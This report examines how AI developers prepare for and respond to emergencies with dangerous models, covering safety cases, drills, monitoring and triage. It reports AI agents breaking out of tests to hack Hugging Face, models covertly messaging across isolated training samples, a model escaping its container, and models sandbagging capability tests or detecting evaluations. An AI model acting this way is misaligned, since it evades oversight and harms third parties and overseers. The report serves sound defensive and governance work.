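# Emergency response capacity at AI developers: preparing for incidents with dangerous models

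## What is emergency response capacity, and which emergencies must an AI developer be ready for?

Emergency response capacity is an organisation's ability to notice a sudden danger, stop it from spreading, warn the people it threatens and return to safe operation. Hospitals, airports and nuclear plants all have it. For an AI developer (a company that builds general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind), the danger comes from one of its own models. The company needs staff who can recognise trouble, someone with authority to act, technical means of stopping the model, a written plan, and enough practice to carry it out.

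In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) listed emergency response capacity, information security and safety culture as features of an organisation that raise or lower the risk from its models. They argued that a developer may have to show in advance that it can detect and manage risks from advanced AI, because these might arise with little notice.

Emergency response limits the harm from a dangerous event once it has started, whereas prevention lowers the chance that it starts. Training a model to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes and testing it before release are both prevention. Suspending the accounts of people who have found a way around the refusals is response. If an event has probability p and would do harm H without a response, and the response averts a fraction r of that harm, then the expected harm is roughly p × H × (1 − r). By this estimate, a developer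 gains as much by halving p through prevention as by averting half the harm through response.

The paper version overstates the benefit of response because it treats p and r as independent, when they are often linked. If a monitoring program misses an agent's first forbidden step, the same blind spot will probably delay the alarm, and responders can't act until someone notices the event.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a literature concerned almost exclusively with prevention and with alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Prevention is not enough, because nobody can show that the probability of an incident is close to zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that reliable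 testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers can release a product without detecting a dangerous capability.

### From training to release

A developer's options in an emergency depend on where the model is. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, starts in pre-training, when tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process enormous quantities of text and other data for weeks or months. During this process, software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Developers then refine the model with selected examples and rewards for good results. In some of this training, the model works as an agent, using tools such as a browser or a command line over many steps. Throughout training, the developer normally holds the only copy and can stop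 the run, although doing so leaves chips idle and loses time.

Internal deployment often comes next. Staff use the new model to write code or run experiments, sometimes well before any customer sees it. The company can still cut off access at any time, but by then the model may hold passwords to the company's systems, and staff may depend on it.

Customers usually reach a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. The model stays on computers that the developer owns or rents, and every request passes through them, so the developer can filter answers, suspend an account, or replace the model for everyone at once. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes), which gives the developer more variants to track.

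A developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download. People then run the model on their own machines, where they can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer can therefore do little about a dangerous open-weight model after release and has to act beforehand.

### Five emergencies

An agent may act outside its permitted bounds while the developer is still training or testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and ran code on 41 of its production servers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Hugging Face reported the intrusion before OpenAI said that its models were responsible, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026). One would expect the developer to notice such an intrusion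 first, because the agents run on its machines and leave logs there. OpenAI also did not notice earlier probing, from 13 May, when it happened; an independent researcher found traces of it months later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

Harm of this kind can grow within hours, since agents work through the night and a developer may run hundreds of them in parallel. How far it grows depends on three features of the setting, which Bengio and colleagues call criticality (how much other people rely on the systems the agent touches), access (what the agent can reach) and permissions (what it is allowed to do there). An agent with a company's cloud computing account can therefore do more harm than a customer-service chatbot.

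An emergency can also start with customers, if a released model turns out to give serious help with a weapon or a large cyberattack. In 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons. Suppose a user posts a prompt that bypasses those safeguards a few months after such a release. Outside researchers, a government testing institute, or the developer's own staff who monitor for misuse might notice it first. If none of them do, the first person to find out may be someone investigating an attack.

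The prompt could spread across the internet in an afternoon. An attacker can use help with hacking the same day, but someone with instructions for a pathogen still has to find materials and do laboratory work, which leaves time to warn the authorities. Switching the model off does not erase the answers that people have already saved.

Stealing a closed model's weights would have roughly the same effect as publishing them, except that the thief would choose who gets them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. According to *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026), a report on the Russian-language site InfoCity, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to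 get into the internal infrastructure of OpenAI's code repository in less than three days, with under $3,000 in model usage. They entered through a flaw in the company's public forum, then exploited a fault in its login system to take over employees' accounts.

OpenAI closed the hole quickly, in 14 hours, but the researchers had reported it through a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. A thief would have kept quiet. The company's security staff might notice large files leaving the network, or they might learn of the theft only when the model turned up somewhere else. Most of what a developer can do in response has to happen before the copying finishes. After that, it can mainly warn others and help them defend themselves.

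A dangerous capability can appear in the middle of training, without a break-in or harm to anyone. Developers can test saved versions of a model while the run continues. For example, a test halfway through a three-month run might show the model finding and exploiting software flaws at a level the company had expected only from a much later system. Only a few of the company's evaluators know. The company has more time in this case, perhaps days, since a model that sits unused on its machines harms no one. The danger grows if training continues, if staff begin to use the model, or if someone steals it. The test result may also understate the model's capability. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told in the prompt that high scores would trigger restrictions.

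Finally, a government may order the company to withdraw a model at short notice. For example, officials might call at noon and set a deadline of midnight, citing intelligence they will not share. Wasil and colleagues suggested that emergency plans could provide for this through "kill switches", mechanisms that halt a model quickly. Executives or lawyers hear of the order before the engineers who have to carry it out. The company may not know how fast the underlying harm is growing, so it has to work to the government's deadline. A rushed withdrawal can also do damage, for instance to a hospital that has built the model into its records system.

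### The response cycle

Cybersecurity teams have handled sudden intrusions for decades and have a standard list of steps for the work: prepare, detect, contain, repair, recover and learn. In April 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced the final version of the third revision of its guidance on this cycle (NIST, 2025). That revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), arranges the same work under six "functions": Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The table matches the steps to these functions and applies them to an agent that has broken out of a test.

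| Step | NIST function | What the developer does about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Govern, Identify, Protect | Names the person who may stop a test; lists every system that test agents could reach; rehearses |
| Detect | Detect | Notices unexpected network traffic and establishes that an agent, and no outside hacker, is producing it |
| Contain | Respond | Halts the agents, cuts their network connection, cancels any passwords they hold |
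| Repair | Respond | Closes the gap they used and removes any files or programs they left behind |
| Recover | Recover | Restores damaged systems and restarts testing under tighter limits |
| Learn | Improvement, a category within Identify | Changes the test design and tells others who run similar tests |

Gruetzemacher points out that if responders lift containment before removing the threat, they are back where they started. He worries in particular about an AI system that works against its responders and has left dormant copies of itself on other machines. That scenario is speculative, but the order also matters with an ordinary stolen password, because an intruder can get back in if responders reconnect the network before cancelling the password. He also adds a verification step between detection and response. This step matters for AI incidents because a victim may not be able to tell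 an AI agent's break-in from a human hacker's.

The previous version of NIST's guidance, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle that a specialist team went through occasionally. Nelson and colleagues say they dropped this model because incidents were relatively rare then and recovery usually took a day or two, whereas organisations now face incidents often and may need weeks or months to recover. Waiting until recovery ends to share lessons is therefore too late, and the current guidance recommends sharing them as soon as they are identified. It also stresses that the work involves many people, including lawyers, press officers and outside suppliers. A cloud provider, for example, may detect an attack before its customer does because it can compare events across all its customers.

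China has a similar scheme on a national scale. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), officials have used these phases for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents, and TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, has recently adopted such a framework for AI. Much of the framework's technical detail is still missing. Both schemes sensibly include some prevention, since the inventory of systems that helps responders during an incident also helps prevent some incidents.

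However, a developer cannot simply hand the five emergencies to its cybersecurity team. NIST's guidance defines an incident as an occurrence that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system without lawful authority, or that breaks or threatens to break the law, security rules or acceptable-use policies. This covers an agent's break-in, the theft of weights, and a customer extracting weapon instructions, which breaks the acceptable-use policy. It does not cover an alarming test result in mid-training, which endangers no information system and breaks no rule, or a government order, which has lawful authority. A response plan that begins when "an incident" occurs might never begin in those two cases.

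### Loss of control

The gravest outcome that emergency planners consider is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as at least one general-purpose AI system running "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider it implausible, while others take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction. Gruetzemacher adopts the definition and argues that responders need a plan for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly. Where it would be impossible, a response plan cannot help, and the only useful work is to build infrastructure beforehand that an AI system could not take over.

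*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the research institute RAND, defines loss of control more broadly, as situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. An agent that attacks another company's servers while its developer can still shut it down might meet this definition, but it doesn't meet the stricter one in the *International AI Safety Report*. From here on, "loss of control" has the stricter meaning.

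On the strict reading, an emergency can turn into loss of control if the response comes too late. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. A thief who runs a stolen model has taken it out of the developer's control, but this does not count as loss of control because the thief controls it. It would count if the model then copied itself to rented computers that neither the thief nor anyone else could trace.

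## How does emergency response fit into an affirmative case for safety?

Companies that build nuclear reactors, and often those that sell infants' cribs, have to show that their products are safe enough. Wasil and colleagues argue that governments should put the same burden on developers of high-risk AI. Under this principle, which they call affirmative safety, a developer must give positive evidence that its activities keep certain risks below set limits, even if nobody has found a danger. If critics had to prove the danger first, a company could carry on with a model that no one understood, and the proof might come only after the model had done damage.

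Wasil and colleagues propose that regulators name the categories of risk and set an acceptable probability for each. The limits in their eight-category example table include 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock and 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions. The limit is 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, and the same for AI systems that escape human control with potentially catastrophic results. They stress that the figures are only illustrations.

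They also leave out the period each figure covers. Nuclear designers, by contrast, must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Without a period, "1 in 100,000" could apply to one model, one company for a year, or the whole industry forever. If it applied to each developer each year, five developers would together run a risk of about 1 in 1,000 over 20 years.

A developer presents its evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The definition of "the system" matters a good deal for emergency response. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary, usually around the parts of the world that the designer controls. If a developer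 draws it around the model alone, the people who would shut the model down are outside it, and the argument can't rely on them. If the boundary includes the company, the argument also has to cover its on-call staff, passwords and plans.

Long adds that engineers usually consider the harm a system could cause when it is used as intended, in the conditions they designed it for. Many AI emergencies start outside those conditions, such as when someone steals a model, a customer gets around the safeguards, or an agent leaves its test environment. A safety case built the usual way could miss all of these.

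### What the developer has to show

Wasil and colleagues divide the evidence into technical and operational. Some of the technical evidence comes from a model's behaviour, for example when testers try to provoke dangerous answers. Some comes from its internals. In one test they suggest, a developer receives several models that behave identically, although some follow instructions only when they infer that someone is watching. The developer then tries to identify those models using its tools for reading model internals. The rest of the technical evidence comes from how the developer built the model, ideally with mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour.

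In 2024 none of this evidence was strong. The authors described models as highly vulnerable to adversarial attack, and said that detailed study of model internals had not yet produced a finding that would meaningfully support a safety argument. They knew of few formal guarantees for frontier models. Operational evidence is important for this reason, since a developer that can't show its model is harmless may still be able to show that it would catch and contain the harm.

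Wasil and colleagues say that a developer may have to show that it can protect its model weights and other sensitive material from theft. They cite Anthropic's 2023 promise not to develop models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse until non-state attackers were unlikely to be able to steal the weights and states could do so only at significant expense.

Wasil and colleagues borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency's approach to safety culture. The agency defines a strong culture as one that, as an overriding priority, gives safety issues the attention their significance warrants. Its reviewers visit plants, interview and survey staff, and examine past decisions. Wasil and colleagues suggest that AI developers could have to score well on a similar independent assessment.

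They ask for three things besides the ability to detect and manage sudden risks. The developer should notify its own senior leaders and national security officials or AI experts in the US government, who must be able to intervene. Its plans should set out adequate responses for both the company and outside parties. Finally, there should be "kill switches" that could let a government halt a dangerous experiment or a company safely withdraw a model. They cite as a precedent OpenAI's 2024 Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, under which safety researchers could "fast-track" information to leaders if a severe risk developed rapidly.

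The passage on emergency response is one paragraph long and gives an assessor very little to measure. The paper specifies a type of attacker that security defences should withstand and an existing method for assessing culture, but it calls only for "sufficient" emergency response measures. It does not mention drills, a time limit or a success rate, or specify who decides that an emergency has begun. A company with a well-written but untested plan could plausibly pass.

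### Security, culture and response

Although Wasil and colleagues list the three operational factors separately, a failure in one can easily undermine another. For example, if security fails, an intruder who steals an administrator's password, or an agent that finds one, can silence alarms, alter records and lock responders out. OpenAI now recommends keeping transcripts of what agents do in tamper-proof storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Such storage is a security measure, but incident investigators need it more than anyone else.

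When barriers between systems are weak, responders can also misjudge what they have to stop. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, OpenAI found that models in training had used an internal software repository as a message board, exchanging requests and answers across training samples that were supposed to stay isolated. An engineer responding to such a case might halt one misbehaving agent and believe the problem solved, while others that had already picked up its messages kept running.

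Tight security can also slow responders. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI reduced "standing privileges", the access that accounts hold all the time, after the break-in at Hugging Face. This leaves less for an intruder to steal, but an engineer who gets an alert at night may have to request access before acting. The emergency plan therefore needs to specify in advance who can get access and how.

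Culture matters most in the first minutes after an alert. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's teams are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This is affirmative safety on a small scale, since the activity has to stop unless someone can show that it is harmless. The rule only works if people are willing to halt an expensive training run on incomplete information, and an employee who was reprimanded for the last false alarm will probably look for reasons to dismiss the next alert.

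*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which examines what AI developers could learn from disasters in other industries, lists organisational cultures of "no bad news", relentless rush and weak internal controls among the preconditions of disaster. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal might fail, but the organisation did not put that knowledge together and act on it.

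Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety roles and rewards for staff who are habitually critical. However, they argue that safety is an emergent property, which depends on how people, machines and incentives interact rather than on any single part. Appointing a safety officer and holding a course may therefore not be enough to fix a developer's culture. An accident can happen while every part works as specified. For example, a monitoring program might raise the right alert and the engineer on duty might promptly pass it to the manager named in the plan, but the agent would keep running while the manager waited for approval from someone on a flight.

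They also warn of "symbolic compliance", when an organisation follows risk management procedures for their own sake. An assessor therefore has to see security, culture and response work together, rather than scoring each one separately and adding up the marks.

Kroll and colleagues look back from disasters, so their evidence cannot show how many organisations had the same habits and came to no harm. They also reject the framing of existential risk from AI, which they think distracts from harms in real systems, so they would not endorse how Wasil and colleagues use safety culture. But Kroll and colleagues' findings about organisations come from other industries and do not depend on that disagreement.

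ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The state still has to prove this in court. Asianet Newsable reports that any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected incident for review, and that the company has promised to disclose the simplest cases within six business days. This process may bring more bad news to light, but an emergency needs a faster channel.

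### How much can a drill prove?

A threshold of 1 in 100,000 turns "sufficient" into a number, and the number is very demanding. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer puts the chance of an agent escaping from its test environment during a project at 1 in 100. Suppose also that every escape the company fails to contain ends in loss of control. Then

chance of loss of control = chance of escape × chance that the response fails.

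To keep the result at or below 1 in 100,000, the response may fail at most once in 1,000 escapes.

A company could claim with 95% confidence that its emergency response fails at most 1 time in 1,000 after 2,995 trials without a failure. If a response fails with probability f, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is (1 − f) to the power n. When f is 1 in 1,000, that chance first drops below 5% at 2,995 trials. Statisticians use the rule of three to approximate this limit as 3 divided by n, where n is the number of trials without a failure.

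At one drill a week, the company would need about 58 years to finish, and a single failure would raise the required total to roughly 4,700 drills. The table shows what smaller numbers of drills without a failure could establish, again assuming the probability of an escape is 1 in 100.

| Drills without a failure | Upper limit on the response's failure rate (95% confidence) | Resulting limit on the chance of loss of control |
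|---|---|---|
| 12 (monthly for a year) | 22% | about 1 in 450 |
| 52 (weekly for a year) | 5.6% | about 1 in 1,800 |
| 300 | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |

The rule also assumes that the drills are representative, which may be harder to achieve than the required number of drills. Kroll and colleagues recall that Boeing offered regulators a subsystem's good record in a military tanker as sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The new version had key differences that nobody communicated to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Similarly, staff who rehearse on a weekday afternoon, with notice, using a scenario they helped to write, have mostly shown how they perform under those conditions. This year's drills will also be weaker evidence if next year's model is better at concealing its actions.

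A response also has several steps, and each can fail. If a company has a nine in ten chance of noticing an escape, of then deciding correctly, and of then halting the agent, its response succeeds only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In the example, the chance of losing control would then be about 1 in 370. For the response to succeed 999 times in 1,000, each step could fail only about once in 3,000.

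Backup means of halting an agent add less safety if they can all fail for the same reason. Three independent means that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in 1,000. But if all three depend on the same network, and it is down one time in a hundred, they will all fail at least one time in a hundred, however many such backups the company adds. Kroll and colleagues warn against assuming that each part rarely fails, multiplying the probabilities and then ignoring the risk.

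Some parts of the response can be tested thousands of times. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. At 35 seconds each, 3,000 tests of such a switch would take about 29 hours. They would show whether the switch works when someone uses it, but not whether anyone would use it in time. OpenAI has also proposed an alert that automatically pauses a run while it calls the person on duty, The Indian Express reports. This removes a slow human decision from the first response, so a company could automate tests of more of the chain. However, repeating the same staged escape 3,000 times would still provide an amount of evidence closer to that from one trial than from 3,000 different ones.

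So drills alone can't establish a figure like 1 in 1,000, though they are much better at disproving one. If a response failed only once in 1,000 times, a company that held 12 drills in a year would have about a 1.2% chance of seeing any failure, so a single failed drill would be strong evidence that the claim is wrong. Drills also reveal specific faults, such as an out-of-date phone number or a switch that nobody has permission to use, which is a large part of why nuclear operators hold exercises. A regulator would learn more from a company's failed drills, and from what it changed afterwards, than from a perfect record, which may only mean the drills were easy.

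A regulator could still give the response some credit. In the example, 12 flawless and realistic drills support a failure rate no higher than 22%, so the company would have to bring the chance of an escape down to about 1 in 22,000 through prevention, instead of 1 in 100,000. Most of the risk reduction would still have to come from prevention.

### Does a good response invite more risk?

One objection to emergency response is that it may lead developers to take less care, just as people with insurance tend to. Insurers call this moral hazard. A developer that trusts its off-switch may train more dangerous models, give its agents more access, or cut its testing short.

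Whether this cancels the benefit depends on how effective the response actually is. A response that contains nine in ten escapes cuts the harm tenfold if the company otherwise behaves as before, so escapes would have to become ten times as frequent to cancel the benefit. If the response contains only half of them, a doubling is enough. The danger is therefore greatest at a company that has a weak response and overrates it, which is easy to do when its plans are untested.

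Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, argues against policies that let companies advance until a safety case fails. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares them to driving towards a cliff and planning to stop near the edge, when the brakes might not slow the car as fast as the driver expected.

Affirmative safety partly addresses the concern that a good emergency response will encourage a company to take more chances. The threshold applies to the risk that remains after everything the developer does, so the company must still show that its total risk is below the limit. But if the regulator accepts an unproven claim that the response fails only once in 1,000 times, the company gets permission to run risks that nobody has shown it can contain. The regulator should credit the response with only as much risk reduction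 as the evidence supports. It could also be stricter, requiring the company to meet the threshold through prevention alone and to have response capacity as well. Improving the response would then not help the company meet the threshold, and the regulator would have to set a separate standard for it.

A company without a good emergency response probably doesn't take more care, either. OpenAI's detection was too poor to catch its agents' early probing of Hugging Face, yet the company was still running tests in July 2026. It became more willing to stop after it had expanded its monitoring. When a model in training got past its network restrictions on 20 September, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. This evidence counts against the objection, but only weakly, because it comes from one company under heavy public pressure.

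OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company's new requirements slow down releases but give it "greater confidence to safely move forward". A sceptic could call this a moral hazard if that confidence exceeds the evidence. On balance, the objection is a good reason to test an emergency response and give it limited credit, but not to go without one, since careful companies will also face some emergencies.

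### Safety cases before training

Affirmative safety was a proposal for regulators when Wasil and colleagues wrote about it. OpenAI voluntarily adopted part of it in August 2026. According to Help Net Security, the company kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment and checked its safeguards.

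In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, it said, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called such cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

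Much of what its guidelines cover is emergency response under other names. According to The Indian Express, they cover containment and live monitoring for misaligned actions. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists other items, including approval by senior leaders, the ability to pause a run and return to an earlier state, escalation as incidents become more severe, and investigation afterwards. The guidelines also make room for dissent through "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that a project has failed and ask why, and this helps a little to counter a culture in which people don't report bad news.

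thezvi thought the list miles ahead of existing practice but doubted that doing all of it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of the suggested improvements bears directly on emergencies: an attempt by a model to do something forbidden should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, or if the model itself breaks off for strategic reasons. Near misses of this kind would give a developer far more practice than real escapes, and more data on whether its detection works.

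The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not internal deployment or release. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment, or from internal deployment to release. It also described its protections as layered, so that if one fails, others should prevent or limit the harm, or alert staff so they can intervene. Emergency response is one of the backups in this scheme when a safeguard fails.

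Westover's main criticism would also apply to these documents. Westover argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Companies will therefore rely on unprincipled judgements under strong pressure to continue, which may lead to "safetywashing", in which a dangerous project continues with a stamp of approval. A second criticism, that safety cases block only dangerous deployments, applies less to OpenAI's version, which also covers training. It still applies in part, because a model is already highly capable when reinforcement learning begins, and someone could steal it then.

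Outside scrutiny is one protection against safetywashing. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI presents their work as a complement to its safety cases, and argues that the access falls short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo will assess, among other things, whether someone reading a model's reasoning could detect an attempt at subversion. METR will look at monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Both tasks concern detection, and none of the tasks that ITPro describes is a rehearsal of what people would do after detecting a problem.

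No regulator has set the thresholds that Wasil and colleagues had in mind. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute says that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. The institute wants to help developers work out best practice, which might later inform formal standards, but says it does not seek to impose requirements.

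Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since come closer to the 2024 proposal. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they propose that companies should have to prove their safeguards are adequate before their models pass each set limit on capability. At the first limit, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as affirmative safety requires. But a capability limit determines only when a company must make its case, and Wasil and colleagues also wanted a limit on risk to determine how strong that case must be. Altman and Brockman leave open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

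## How would a developer notice an emergency and decide that it is one?

An emergency response can't begin until someone notices a danger and the incident commander, who directs the response while an incident lasts, declares an emergency. Before the commander decides whether to declare one, the person on duty has to judge how serious the signal is (triage), and staff have to investigate without destroying the evidence.

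A developer may detect a problem and still not declare an emergency. On 27 June 2026, weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

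### Where signals come from

Internal monitoring is usually the fastest way to notice an emergency, because the agents run on the developer's own machines. Capability tests give earlier warning, since they show what a model could do before it has done it.

Employees notice things that no alert covers. Axios reports that a month before the June alert, an internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent use the message board and agents reach the internet without permission. A researcher at Anthropic was in a park when he learned from an unexpected email that a model he was testing had broken out of its container, the closed environment it ran in. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project that writes security guidance, found the story in a footnote to Anthropic's April 2026 documentation for its Mythos Preview model. Although a company can't plan for such luck, it can give every employee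 one number to call when something looks wrong.

Other signals come from outside the developer. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a scheme in which a developer lists its "triggers" before release, including unusual patterns of use and outside reports of misuse. Those reports need to reach the person on duty quickly, because a victim's message to customer support on a Friday evening may otherwise go unread until Monday.

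Outside reports matter because the developer and the victim usually see different parts of the same event. Gomez, Harré and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026). A developer may see its model help a user with a weapon but never learn what the user did next, while the people who could assess the harm can't see the conversation. They add that developers see most hazards first but have the least incentive to report them.

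An incident at one developer is also a signal for the others, which should search their own logs for the same thing. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Companies that rent out computing power might notice a model copying itself onto their machines. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which covers using public sources to detect loss of control, recommends structured sharing of incident signals and detection teams that cross professional boundaries.

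The most serious cases might produce no clear alarm. In a *Q&A* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, predicts that loss of control would build gradually, without obvious warning signs. Staff would then have to connect events that look minor one at a time, such as one agent contacting a forbidden address on Monday and another being found with an unfamiliar password on Wednesday. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies assess several incidents as one if they share a root cause and occur within a set period. EU rules already require financial firms to do this with their computer failures.

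### Who sorts them

Most companies already have security staff on call, but those staff may misread an AI incident. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) describes several ways AI incidents differ from ordinary cyber incidents. There may be no attacker, because a harmless prompt can set off a harmful output. If there is one, the attack may be a few sentences of plain English planted in a document that the model reads. Investigators can't simply rerun the event, because a model generally won't give exactly the same output twice. The fix may require retraining the model or reverting to an earlier version, while an ordinary incident might need only a software patch.

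CoSAI therefore wants model engineers and data scientists on the response team alongside security analysts and lawyers. OpenAI's July incident supports this advice. According to the company's technical report, the alert that finally set off its response, on 19 July, concerned unusual activity by internal research accounts. A security analyst would reasonably suspect a hacker with a stolen password, while the researcher who set up the evaluation is more likely to recognise the activity as the work of the company's own agents.

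In CoSAI's scheme, the team first confirms that the incident is real, classifies it, and works out which parts of the system it affects. It then sets a priority based on severity, how far the damage could spread, legal exposure and the effect on customers. In a sample division of roles, a model engineer declares the incident and the incident commander is accountable for the declaration. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that written playbooks also distinguish incidents a company can handle internally from those that require coordinated disclosure.

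CoSAI wrote mostly for organisations that defend their AI systems against attackers, and its example of a "rogue" agent is one that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks". A frontier developer should probably start triage with two more urgent questions, whether the model can still act and what it can reach. If an agent is running and holds a working password, staff should stop it before they discuss how to classify it.

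### What to keep

Responders can easily destroy the evidence they need. Deleting a runaway agent's files stops it from using them, but may also remove the only record of where it has been. CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, including of the model weights, and documenting every action responders take. Investigators also need the prompts, the model's version and settings, its raw outputs, and a log of each tool it used.

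Such copies helped in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, so the two companies were probably looking at the same incident. If the responders had wiped the account without preserving the files, they might have taken much longer to make the connection.

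But copying evidence takes time, and an agent can do more damage in the meantime. The best solution is to record most of the evidence continuously, before anything goes wrong. CoSAI acknowledges that storage is limited and advises companies to decide at the design stage what to keep. Responders can often collect the rest by cutting the agent's connections first and then copying its files. They also have to guard the copies, because a dangerous model's weights are worth stealing.

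### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose, as an invented example, that customers run a million agent sessions a day and 10 of them are dangerous. A very good monitoring program might catch 9 of those 10 and wrongly flag only 0.1% of the other 999,990, or about 1,000 sessions. Staff would then receive about 1,009 alerts a day, of which 9, or about 0.9%, would be real.

If each alert takes 10 minutes to check, the company needs 168 hours of work a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts. Covering those shifts seven days a week takes about 30 people, before holidays and illness. If each check took the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for ruling out a serious alert, the company would need almost 90 people.

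Each reviewer would see about 240 alerts a week, of which two would be real. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right more than 99% of the time. Hiring more reviewers would not help detect the tenth dangerous session, which never produced an alert, so the company would still depend on employees and outsiders to report it.

Automatic shutdown makes sense only if it affects a small part of the service. Switching off the whole service at every alert would take it down about every 86 seconds. If an alert paused only the session that caused it, about 1,000 customers a day out of a million would be interrupted, and nine dangerous sessions would stop immediately.

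A second check can reduce the alerts to a number that staff can manage. If it passes on 8 of the 9 real alerts and 1% of the false ones, staff would get 18 alerts a day, 8 of them real. Spending half an hour on each would take nine hours of work in total. However, the second check would miss one real session that the first had caught. The calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, which may not be true if they use similar models.

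Inside the company, if researchers run 1,000 test sessions and 10 are dangerous, the same monitor raises 9 real alerts and about 1 false one. Pausing the whole test after any alert is then reasonable, although the same rule would make no sense for customers. The false alarm rate would be higher in a hacking test, where the agents are supposed to attack things. A developer should therefore measure how often its alerts are real in each setting and choose the automatic response accordingly.

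### What turns an anomaly into an emergency?

There is no agreed threshold for deciding that an incident is an emergency. In a 2025 study for RAND, Somani and colleagues applied ideas from emergency preparedness to loss of control, which they define broadly, and examined detection, escalation and containment. They focused on Western institutions.

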